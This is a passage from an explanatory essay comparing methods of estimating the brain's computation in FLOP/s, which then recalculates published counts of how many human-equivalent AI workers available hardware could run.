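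Gap junctions are harder to dismiss. They connect two cells directly and pass electrical signals in a fraction of a millisecond, whether or not either cell is firing. If a model has to update each one every millisecond, gap junctions will take as much compute as ordinary synapses unless they are about a thousand times rarer. Biologists agree that they are less common, but Carlsmith has no count to show that they are rare enough. He relies mainly on his impression that neuroscientists consider their role minor.

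Neurons also affect their neighbours through electric fields, but these seem to change a neighbour's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts. A resting neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire.

### Adding up the range

The estimates for transmission, firing and learning each range from about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Their sum is about 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter.

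Carlsmith did not estimate the three ranges independently, so their similarity is not evidence that they are right. He started with one FLOP per spike through a synapse and noted that 10 to 100 times as much would cover various more complex models.

### Earlier estimates

Writers on computing and AI had been making the same kind of calculation for decades. Carlsmith quotes the inputs behind estimates by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the chip designer Carver Mead (1990), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), Kurzweil (1999), Sarpeshkar (2010) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). The estimates use different units, including bits and "calculations" as well as FLOP.

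| Author | Synapses | Spikes per second | Product | Published total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 | 10^12 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Mead | 10^16 | 10 | 10^17 | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Sarpeshkar | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 × 10^16 | 10^17 |

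Five of the seven totals are between 10^16 and 10^17, but they come from very different inputs. Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many synapses as Merkle and a firing rate twenty times as high. Sarpeshkar assumed far fewer spikes than either, but assigned about 50 FLOP to each. Mead's total is a tenth of the product of his own inputs, so he seems to have made an error. Freitas's total is low partly because he divided bits by 64 to convert them into operations on 64-bit numbers.

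Most of these estimates also use average firing rates that Lennie's energy calculation rules out. At one spike per second, Bostrom's total would fall to 10^15 and Kurzweil's to 10^14. All seven estimates count spikes through synapses, and Carlsmith points out that if this is the wrong thing to count, none of them is a good guide.

Merkle also estimated the brain's synaptic operations per second without counting spikes or synapses directly. He instead estimated how much energy it takes to send a spike a given distance and how many synapses the spike passes on the way. This gave 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second, twice the top of Carlsmith's range for spikes through synapses.

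### Dendrites and single-neuron networks

The most specific evidence for a much higher figure comes from dendrites. They can combine signals in complicated ways and even produce their own spikes, whereas simple models represent them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body.

This extra processing may take little compute to model. If an addition takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear operation, such as applying a threshold, takes 10, then adding a neuron's 1,000 inputs and applying one nonlinear operation takes 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendritic branches each add 100 of those inputs and apply their own nonlinear operation before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. A branching tree cannot have more nonlinear operations than inputs, which limits the increase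 to about elevenfold.

But this argument, which Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith, assumes that the model already processes every input at every time step. A neuron with 1,000 synapses and one spike per synapse per second receives only about one spike each millisecond. If the model computes only when a spike arrives, adding 100 dendritic operations every millisecond could easily multiply the required compute by a hundred or more.

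In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues tested the complexity of a whole neuron by training artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. The neuron was a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, with spikes arriving at random at 1,278 synapses. Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which Carlsmith calculates needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about a million H100s at peak speed.

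Much of the complexity comes from NMDA receptors, which respond to both voltage and the chemical signal and stay active for a relatively long time. When Beniaguev's team removed their effect from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) reports that a single dendritic branch with NMDA synapses can also be modeled with one hidden layer of just a few units. The large network therefore seems necessary only when NMDA receptors are spread over the whole dendritic tree.

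Later work found much smaller networks that do the same job. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the earlier network was large because its design suited neurons poorly. Their network keeps a small set of internal variables that fade at different speeds, much as a neuron's voltage and chemical concentrations do. It needed about 53,000 parameters to reach the accuracy that Beniaguev's team had called sufficient, compared with about 10 million for the original. A version that first sums the inputs from neighbouring synapses into branches needed about 8,000.

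Fewer parameters should mean less computation. If each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the original network's 10 million parameters require 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's count. The table applies this rule to the smaller networks too, so its totals are approximate. The LSTM is a standard network with memory that Spieler's team used for comparison.

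| Network | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | 10^11 neurons | 17 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev and colleagues | 10,000,000 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^20 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 | 9 × 10^18 |
| Leaky-memory network | 53,000 | 1 × 10^8 | 1 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Leaky-memory network with branches | 8,000 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 |

The last column leaves out the cerebellum, which lowers each total by a factor of about six. Multiplying by 10^11 treats every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, but about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses.

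With the smallest network, the estimate is between 3 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, far below 2 × 10^21 but still above the top of Carlsmith's range. Even smaller networks may exist, as Beniaguev's team acknowledged about their own. But there seems to be a limit to the simplification. Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions needed 10 to 20 internal variables, many more than simple neuron models have, and that accuracy fell significantly when they removed the network's hidden layer.

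It is also unclear how much of this precision a brain needs. The networks had to match the timing of individual spikes, but Carlsmith suspects the average firing rate is often enough. The networks also imitate a simulated neuron, and nobody knows how closely the simulation matches a real one.

A system can be hard to predict without being good at computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev's team proposed testing a neuron's abilities directly by training a living pyramidal neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that it would work.

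### Levels of brain emulation

Some of the highest estimates come from research on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. They estimated 10^15 FLOP/s for modelling populations of neurons, 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 FLOP/s for a model that adds the cell's chemistry (the metabolome), and 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

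In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that emulation would require a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. AI Impacts lists requirements of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the three levels that participants found most plausible. The lowest of these is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Much of the gap at the lower end comes from how often the model updates its synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom's method for a spiking network multiplies 10^15 components by 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second. The result is 10^19 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith notes does not match the 10^18 they published. If each component needed an update only when a spike arrived, about once a second, the same method would give 10^16 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range.

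The estimates for finer levels of detail also apply to copying a particular brain, which may require including the chemistry because nobody knows which parts are safe to leave out. A count of AI workers needs only enough computation to do the brain's tasks. The poll is also weak evidence because the attendees were unlikely to be typical of neuroscientists. They included Merkle and Freitas, who had both published their own brain estimates.

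### Reasons the range could be too high

The brain may use many neurons where a computer would need one number. Neurons are noisy, so a group of them can represent a quantity more reliably than a single cell can. In 2017 Wärnberg and Kumar suggested that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A model that worked with such variables directly might need far less computation than the spike count implies. Carlsmith says this is the subject he would most like to investigate further.

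Counting parts can also give absurd results when nobody knows how a machine works. Carlsmith applies the method to Nvidia's V100, an older accelerator with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. One FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip can perform only about 10^14. The estimate is about 200,000 times too high because each arithmetic operation uses many transistors. Synapses might likewise be too small a unit for the brain, but the example cannot show how much this would inflate the estimate. The estimate could also be too low if a model based on synapses left out something essential.

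Leaving out whole regions would probably save less compute. A few people have no cerebellum, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, although others describe severe impairments. The cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons, but it uses less than 10% of the energy and perhaps has only a small share of the synapses. Some tasks, such as surgery, may also depend on it.

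### Carlsmith's verdict

Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and sees less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He gives less weight to the other methods, which compare brain regions with machines, apply physical limits on energy, or measure communication between neurons.

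He lists many ways in which the true figure could be higher, but they are not independent. If synapses do complex computing that no model can simplify, dendrites probably do too. The chance that at least one item on the list is right is therefore lower than its length suggests.

These probabilities are personal judgements, and Carlsmith's background is in philosophy rather than neuroscience. He spoke with more than 30 experts, but they were not a representative sample, and he thinks how he found them may have favoured people with lower estimates. Neuroscientists have not reached a consensus. Some start from simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the complexity of the biology and ask for evidence that a model can leave it out. Data from living brains is so limited that a researcher's starting point can determine their answer.

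The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers the models that Carlsmith considers plausibly adequate, and is not a confidence interval. His stated probabilities allow an almost 50% chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is too little, and he does not give a probability that more than 10^17 is needed.

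## Brain estimates from matched functions, energy limits and communication

Carlsmith's three other methods estimate B from machines that do the same job as part of the brain, from the brain's energy use and from the amount of information that moves between neurons.

### Matching a machine to part of the brain

The functional method needs two numbers, the cost of running the machine and the share of the brain that does the same job:

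B = machine's FLOP/s / share of the brain

If a machine needs 10^10 FLOP/s to do the work of 1% of the brain, the estimate of B is 10^12 FLOP/s. The estimate is too low if the machine does only part of that work. It is also wrong if that 1% of the brain does more or less computing for its size than the rest.

The task has to be one brains are good at. A computer can multiply two ten-digit numbers with one FLOP. If the same multiplication occupied a person's whole brain for ten minutes, the method would give a B of 1/600 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a fairer test, because animals have always had to spot food and predators.

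### Moravec's retina

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye. It does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec, who worked on robot vision, treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion. His robots needed about 100 calculations for each detection. He allowed ten detections per second for each fibre, because people stop seeing separate frames at about that rate:

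1,000,000 fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The retina does more than Moravec's robots did. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash is missing, adjust to different light levels and suppress vision while the eye jumps. People can also notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, so ten detections a second may be too few. But the neuroscientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate.

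The scaling factor is less certain than the cost of the retina. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar's figure is 0.4 grams, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy. Other ways of comparing the two give different factors again:

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | B from Moravec's 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3–10^4 | 10^12–10^13 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |
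| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3–10^5 | 4 × 10^12–10^14 |
| Synapses | 10^5–10^6 | 10^14–10^15 |

Sandberg preferred to scale by neurons, because the retina and the brain are different kinds of tissue. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so scaling by neuron count underestimates the computation in the rest of the brain. If computation depends mainly on synapses, as the mechanistic method assumes, the last row is the natural choice. But that row relies on a count of about a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith could not tell where that number came from.

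The retina may also be unrepresentative of the brain. It learns less than the rest of the brain, has fewer connections between its cells and sends fewer signals back to earlier stages, all of which could mean that imitating it takes less compute. Moravec thought it more likely that evolution had packed more computation into the retina than into most brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina experts were fairly sympathetic to estimating the brain's compute by scaling up from the retina.

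### Neural networks that imitate the retina

More recent models of the retina require far more computation. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict when a salamander's ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, would fire in response to natural images. The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Most of this is used to process the image, so the same network could predict the output of many cells with little extra computation.

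Carlsmith divides the network's computation among 2,500 cells, which gives about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a retina with a million of them. A typical experiment involves only 5 to 15 cells, and dividing by ten instead would make the total about 200 times higher. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, trained on primate cells, gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina if each cell needs its own copy. With the same scaling factors as before, the two networks' figures imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

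These networks have a harder task than Moravec's robots because they must reproduce spike timing, and they still don't cover everything the retina does. But they also seem wasteful. An image classifier running ten times a second needs only about 10^10 FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network, even though its input images have 60 times as many values and it also identifies the object. Carlsmith treats the retina networks as weak evidence that B could be above 10^17.

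### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith bases his own functional estimate on EfficientNet-B2, a classifier of that kind that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The right answer is among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly the score of one person who took the same test. The network needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so Carlsmith uses 10^10 FLOP/s.

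He compares the network with the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. Networks trained to classify images develop detectors for edges, curves and colours, as the visual cortex does. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues used such a network to predict how neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys respond to natural images. It accounted for about half of the variation in their responses that a model could have explained.

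To get from there to a brain estimate, Carlsmith also has to guess how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to classifying images and how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully. He takes V1 to have 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons and the whole visual cortex to have 1% to 10%.

| Estimate | Capacity used for classifying | Share of the brain | Increase in network cost | B |
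|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1%–1% | 10 times | 10^13–10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01%–0.1% | 100 times | 10^15–10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003%–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

In the middle row, for example, a hundredfold increase brings the network to 10^12 FLOP/s, and dividing by 0.01% to 0.1% gives 10^15 to 10^16.

Carlsmith calls both guesses "very made-up". The share may not even be meaningful, because the visual cortex does much more than name objects. In mice, V1 activity also depends on the animal's movement and where it thinks it is in a maze. In the monkeys Cadena's team studied, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the V1 neurons. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even a tiny fraction, such as a millionth, might not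 be a safe answer.

The increase in the network's computation is just as uncertain. Image classifiers' performance fell by 40% to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to be less predictable. A larger model did better but needed about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. It still fell short of human vision, so Carlsmith multiplied by another factor of ten for his high estimate, without claiming evidence for that number.

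A functional estimate also depends on which network is chosen, and therefore partly on how efficient the available software is. ResNet-152, an older image classifier, needs about ten times as much computation per image, so starting with it would raise every estimate in the table tenfold. EfficientDet-D7, which also locates the objects in an image, needs 300 times as much.

Carlsmith takes the comparison as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low. To get a B well above 10^17, he would have to assume that the classifier uses only about 0.1% of the computation needed to do the work of 1% of V1, which seems low to him.

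### Drexler's speech and translation systems

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler applied the same method to several tasks that neural networks could already do. AI Impacts reports his conclusion that the brain's "basic functional capacity" is less than 10^15 FLOP/s. The table includes two of his comparisons and one that Kurzweil made in 2005 using software by Lloyd Watts.

| Task | System | FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | B |
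|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Deep Speech 2 | 10^9 | More than 0.1% | Less than 10^12 |
| Translating one sentence per second | Google's translation network | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |
| Locating sounds | Watts's software | 10^11 | 0.1% | 10^14 |

Drexler's limit of 10^15 FLOP/s leaves a lot of room for error in the share of the brain each task is assumed to use. The translation estimate would reach the limit only if translating used as little as 0.01% of the brain, or about 9 million neurons, and the speech estimate only if transcribing used a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons.

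The larger problem is that the machines may not do the same job as the brain. Deep Speech 2 turns sounds into text, while a person listening to the same words also follows what they mean, judges the speaker's mood and plans a reply. If most of the brain activity goes to this other work, 0.1% is too large a share and B is too low. Drexler also had to choose tasks that machines could do at the time, and the tasks machines can do first may need the least computation.

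### The energy limit

The limit method is meant to set an upper limit on B. It relies on Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information.

Erasing a bit resets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so two possible states become one. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of states a system can be in, so erasing the bit lowers the computer's entropy by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At absolute temperature T, this means releasing at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat.

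The relevant temperature for the brain is about 310 kelvin, because its heat leaves through the blood and skull. The energy for one bit is then:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most:

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

In 2016, Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10^22, which is 2.3 times the correct value of 7 × 10^21. He also used 20 watts and body temperature, but his energy per bit was 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. That would be correct at about 136 kelvin (−137 °C), so a slightly different body temperature cannot explain the difference. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the correct natural logarithm (0.693). This gives 1.29 × 10^-21 joules and a limit of 1.55 × 10^22, which rounds to his published figure.

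Even this limit is generous, because the lowest estimates of the brain's energy use are about 10 watts, and perhaps 40% of that goes to upkeep, such as making proteins, instead of signalling. With the remaining 6 watts, the limit would be 2 × 10^21. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the next step.

### From erased bits to FLOP

Ordinary computers erase bits when they calculate. An 8-bit addition, for example, takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so at least eight bits are lost unless the computer saves them. The number of bits erased per FLOP determines the ceiling:

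| Assumption | Bits erased per FLOP | Ceiling on B |
|---|---|---|
| One FLOP can replace whatever the brain does with each erased bit | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| 8-bit arithmetic with no other losses | 8 | About 10^21 |
| 8-bit multiplication with an efficient current circuit design | 512 | About 10^19 |

The last two rows give limits for a computer that runs on the brain's energy budget. These limits would apply to the brain only if it worked like that computer.

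In principle, a computer can avoid erasing bits almost entirely. For example, multiplication becomes reversible if the computer keeps one input, because it can then work out the other from the answer. A computer can do any calculation reversibly with modestly more time and memory. A brain made of reversible parts could do far more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second without breaking any law of physics.

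The ceiling therefore also assumes that each useful operation in the brain uses at least as much energy as erasing a bit, and that one FLOP is enough to replace that operation. Carlsmith finds both assumptions plausible, mainly because the brain seems to use far more energy than the minimum. A single spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT, whereas Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit is 0.69 kT. Even one molecule of ATP, the chemical that supplies most of the brain's energy, releases about 25 kT.

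The brain's ATP use gives a lower ceiling. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would limit B to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Michael Frank, a reversible computing researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, was not convinced. He thought some processes in the brain might be close to reversible, though he saw no sign that biology works like the hardware engineers in his field are trying to build. Such hardware would have to be extremely precise, whereas the brain is warm and noisy, and carries chemical signals by diffusion, which always increases entropy.

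Carlsmith thinks B is very unlikely to exceed 7 × 10^21, but he does not regard this as a strict physical limit. The arguments he finds most convincing are about how wasteful the brain's parts are, and they would be about as strong without Landauer's principle.

The ceiling also does not show how far below it B might be. It is 7 million times his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, so both ends of the mechanistic range are well below it. It is evidence mainly against the highest emulation estimates, such as the 10^25 FLOP/s for a model that includes the cell's chemistry.

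### Traversed edges per second

The communication method is based on the idea that a well-designed computer balances calculation with data movement, so how much a brain communicates might suggest how much it computes.

AI Impacts measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a supercomputer test in which the machine searches a large random network of points joined by lines, called edges. The score is the number of edges the machine follows each second. AI Impacts treats the brain's neurons as points and its synapses as edges, so each spike through a synapse counts as one traversal. This puts the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

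AI Impacts then looked at eight supercomputers and found that they managed about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or one traversed edge for every 588 FLOP. If brains had the same ratio, the calculation would be:

0.18 × 10^14 × 588 ≈ 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s

6.4 × 10^14 × 588 ≈ 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The published range is slightly lower, at 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17, apparently because it is based on the median ratio of 1.9 billion (526 FLOP per edge) instead of the mean of 1.7 billion. The difference is about 12%.

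A more serious problem is that the brain's TEPS is the same quantity as its spikes through synapses per second. The communication method therefore repeats the mechanistic calculation, but with 526 FLOP per spike through a synapse instead of Carlsmith's 1 to 100, so an error in the spike count affects both estimates. The top of the range also requires about two spikes per neuron per second, more than Lennie's energy calculation allows. At his average of 0.16 spikes per second, the result would be about 1.5 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

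The 526 FLOP ratio mostly reflects how engineers divide their budgets between processors and connections, rather than what a spike does, because following an edge in the supercomputer test takes almost no floating-point arithmetic. That division has changed over time. Christiano notes that older processors did less computation per unit of communication than modern graphics chips do. Evolution also faced different constraints from a supercomputer designer, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated how well the ratio applies to brains.

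### Comparing the brain with one chip

Christiano's version of the method uses Nvidia's V100, an older accelerator that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. He estimates that a spike carries about ten bits and uses this to calculate how many bytes the brain moves over short and long distances. The V100 moves more bytes over both, so he suggests the brain may do no more computing than the chip, which would put B at 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

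This assumes that evolution is about as good at designing computation as it is at designing communication. But there are other things to compare. Scaling the V100's FLOP/s in proportion to each one gives very different answers:

| Quantity compared | V100 | Brain | Implied B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication, bytes per second | 3 × 10^11 | 10^9 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power, watts | 300 | 20 | 7 × 10^12 |
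| Short-distance communication, bytes per second | 10^12 | 10^11 | 10^13 |
| Memory, bytes | 3 × 10^10 | 10^14–10^15 | 3 × 10^17–3 × 10^18 |

The memory row assumes one byte per synapse, which would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to hold. The estimates span seven orders of magnitude, so the result depends almost entirely on which quantity one compares. Carlsmith had not checked Christiano's communication figures and gives this method little weight.

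### How far the methods agree

The four methods produce different kinds of figures. Some are attempts at a central estimate, some are amounts that should be sufficient, and the energy limit is an upper bound.

| Method | B in FLOP/s | Type of figure | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13–10^17 | Sufficient amount | FLOP needed per spike, especially for learning |
| Functional: Moravec's retina | 10^14, or 10^12–10^15 with other scaling factors | Central estimate | Scaling from the retina to the brain |
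| Functional: retina networks | 10^16–10^20 | Sufficient amount | Number of cells one network can cover |
| Functional: visual cortex | 10^13–3 × 10^17 | Central estimate | Share of the cortex used to classify images |
| Functional: Drexler | Less than 10^15 | Sufficient amount | Whether the machine does the same job as the brain |
| Limit | 7 × 10^21 | Ceiling | Replacing each operation in the brain with one FLOP |
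| Communication: TEPS | 10^16–3 × 10^17 | Central estimate | Applying a ratio from supercomputers to brains |
| Communication: V100 | 10^14 or less | Sufficient amount | Choice of what to compare |

The mechanistic, retina and visual-cortex estimates overlap between 10^13 and 10^15 FLOP/s, and Drexler's limit is at the top of that range. The TEPS estimate and the retina networks are higher. The limit method is compatible with all of these ranges, but this is weak support because any estimate below its upper bound would be compatible.

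Agreement between methods is stronger evidence than agreement within one method, as long as the methods could not be wrong for the same reason. The seven older estimates from Merkle, Kurzweil and others all depend on spikes being the right unit, but Moravec's figure for the compute an edge detector needs and Drexler's for a translation system do not depend on that assumption.

By this standard, some of the agreement is weak evidence. The TEPS estimate uses the same spike count as the mechanistic method. The visual-cortex range matches the mechanistic one closely, but Carlsmith guessed its most important inputs, and a different guess could easily have moved it by a factor of ten or more. Ranges this wide would often overlap even if the methods were unrelated.

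The best independent support for a B of 10^15 or less comes from Moravec and Drexler. Their estimates, made about thirty years apart, use different machines, tasks and parts of the brain, and neither requires assuming a number of FLOP per spike. But both estimates are too low if machines that detect edges or translate sentences do only a small part of what the matching brain regions do.

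## Published counts and how far the brain estimate moves them

Published counts of human-equivalent AI workers range from about two hundred to three trillion. They differ because they use brain estimates between 10^14 and 10^18 FLOP/s and because they start from different hardware in different years. Repeating each calculation with other brain estimates separates the effect of the brain estimate from that of the hardware.

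### The world's hardware in 2016

Grace put the world's computing hardware at between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second. Her total covered computers of every kind, whereas recent counts include only AI accelerators. The published brain estimates she used ran from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. At the median, the division gives:

2 × 10^20 / 10^18 = 200 brains

1.5 × 10^21 / 10^18 = 1,500 brains

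She described this as "about a hundred or a thousand" extra brains. With the smallest brain estimate, her larger hardware figure gives 50 million brains, so she concluded that the world's computers could add fewer than a hundred million minds, about 1% of the population. With the largest estimate, a single brain would need between 6,700 and 50,000 times the world's computers.

The caption of Grace's graph calls 2 × 10^20 the "high" hardware figure and 1.5 × 10^21 the "low" one, which looks like a mistake. She considered the line for high hardware and a median brain the most plausible. That line starts at 1,500 brains if the labels were swapped, and at 200 if they are correct.

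Grace compared her median result to the staff of a project that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages. She also projected that if hardware grew by 25% a year, the count would still be below the world's population after fifty years. Growth at that rate multiplies the hardware by about 70,000, which turns 1,500 brains into 105 million. If she had used 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the count would have risen from 1.5 million to about 100 billion, more than ten times the number of people alive. Her median count would also pass the world's population, in about 25 years, if hardware grew by 86% a year, the highest rate she considered.

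The AI chips running in mid-2026 have a combined peak of about 4.5 × 10^22 operations per second, 30 times Grace's larger figure for all the world's computers. Those chips equal 45 million brains at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, but would equal 45,000 if the median brain estimate had stayed at 10^18. The count has therefore risen by a factor of 30,000 since 2016, with a factor of 30 coming from hardware and a factor of 1,000 from the lower brain estimate.

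### One developer's training cluster

*Counting AGIs* uses a brain estimate in the third of its five methods. It starts from Epoch AI's projections of the largest possible training run in each year, assumes that the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and supposes that the developer then uses the same chips to run the finished model. For 2025:

2.43 × 10^26 FLOP / 8.64 × 10^6 seconds = 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s

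2.8 × 10^19 / 10^15 = 28,000 workers

For 2030, a training run of 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP gives 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which the post divides by its only brain estimate, 10^15 FLOP/s, to get 22 million workers. Across the usual range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, its count would run from 280 to 2.8 million for 2025 and from 220,000 to 2.2 billion for 2030.

This method starts from the computation a training run actually delivers, so it needs no separate deduction for idle arithmetic units. It probably overstates what the cluster could do, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak when running a model than when training one. But it leaves out every chip the developer was not using for the training run. OpenAI's chips had a combined peak of 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2025, over a hundred times the post's figure for that year. At 5% to 30% utilisation, they would match 175,000 to about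 1 million brains of 10^15 FLOP/s each.

The post's table of results skips 2033, so its last two rows are labelled a year too late. The 139 million workers listed for 2035 are the post's projection for 2034, and its projection for 2035 is 208 million.

A more confusing mistake is in the post's adjustment for inefficient software. It introduces a number called "capabilities per token", which is 1 if a model needs as many tokens as a person to do a piece of work and 0.1 if it needs ten times as many. The post's formula is:

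Compute ÷ (Inference per AGI × Capabilities per Token) = AGI Population

Setting capabilities per token to 0.1 would make the formula's denominator ten times smaller and the population ten times larger, so less efficient software would produce more workers. The post's table instead reduces the 2030 population from 22 million workers to about 2.1 million. The table is right, and the formula should multiply compute by capabilities per token.

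In a brain-based count, this adjustment has the same effect as a larger divisor. A value of 0.1 raises the compute needed per worker from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The lowest value in the table, 0.00001, raises it to 10^20 FLOP/s and leaves about 220 workers in 2030. The post's adjustment for inefficient software can therefore lower the count by up to five orders of magnitude, while the usual range of brain estimates spans four.

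Other writers also calculate how many copies of a model its training cluster could run, but without a brain estimate. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it.

### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a larger count in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argued that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. A footnote gives his assumptions, which are 10^30 FLOP to train the system and 10^14 FLOP/s to run it:

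10^30 FLOP / 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

That is enough to run 317 million copies for one year. He compared this number with the world's working-age population and with the staff of Intel or Google. It is 6% of the about 5 billion people of working age and more than a thousand times the staff of either company.

The result depends on the training time as well as the brain estimate, because 10^30 FLOP is a total amount of computation, and dividing it by the training time gives the
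chips' speed. If training took 100 days, as *Counting AGIs* assumes, the developer's chips could run 1.2 billion copies at once. If it took three years, they could run about 106 million.

Karnofsky adapted his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates when developers will be able to afford to train transformative AI. His 10^14 FLOP/s is a tenth of her central estimate, and he chose it to fit a scenario in which such AI arrives around 2036. With the same training computation, the count would be 32 million if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and 317,000 if it runs at 10^17. The lower count is about the staff of one large technology company, while Karnofsky's own estimate gives about a thousand times as many.

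Doing 10^30 FLOP in a year takes an average of 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That happens to equal the combined 8-bit peak of all the AI chips running at the end of 2025, so at full speed those chips could match as many 10^14 FLOP/s brains as Karnofsky counted.

### Three trillion researchers

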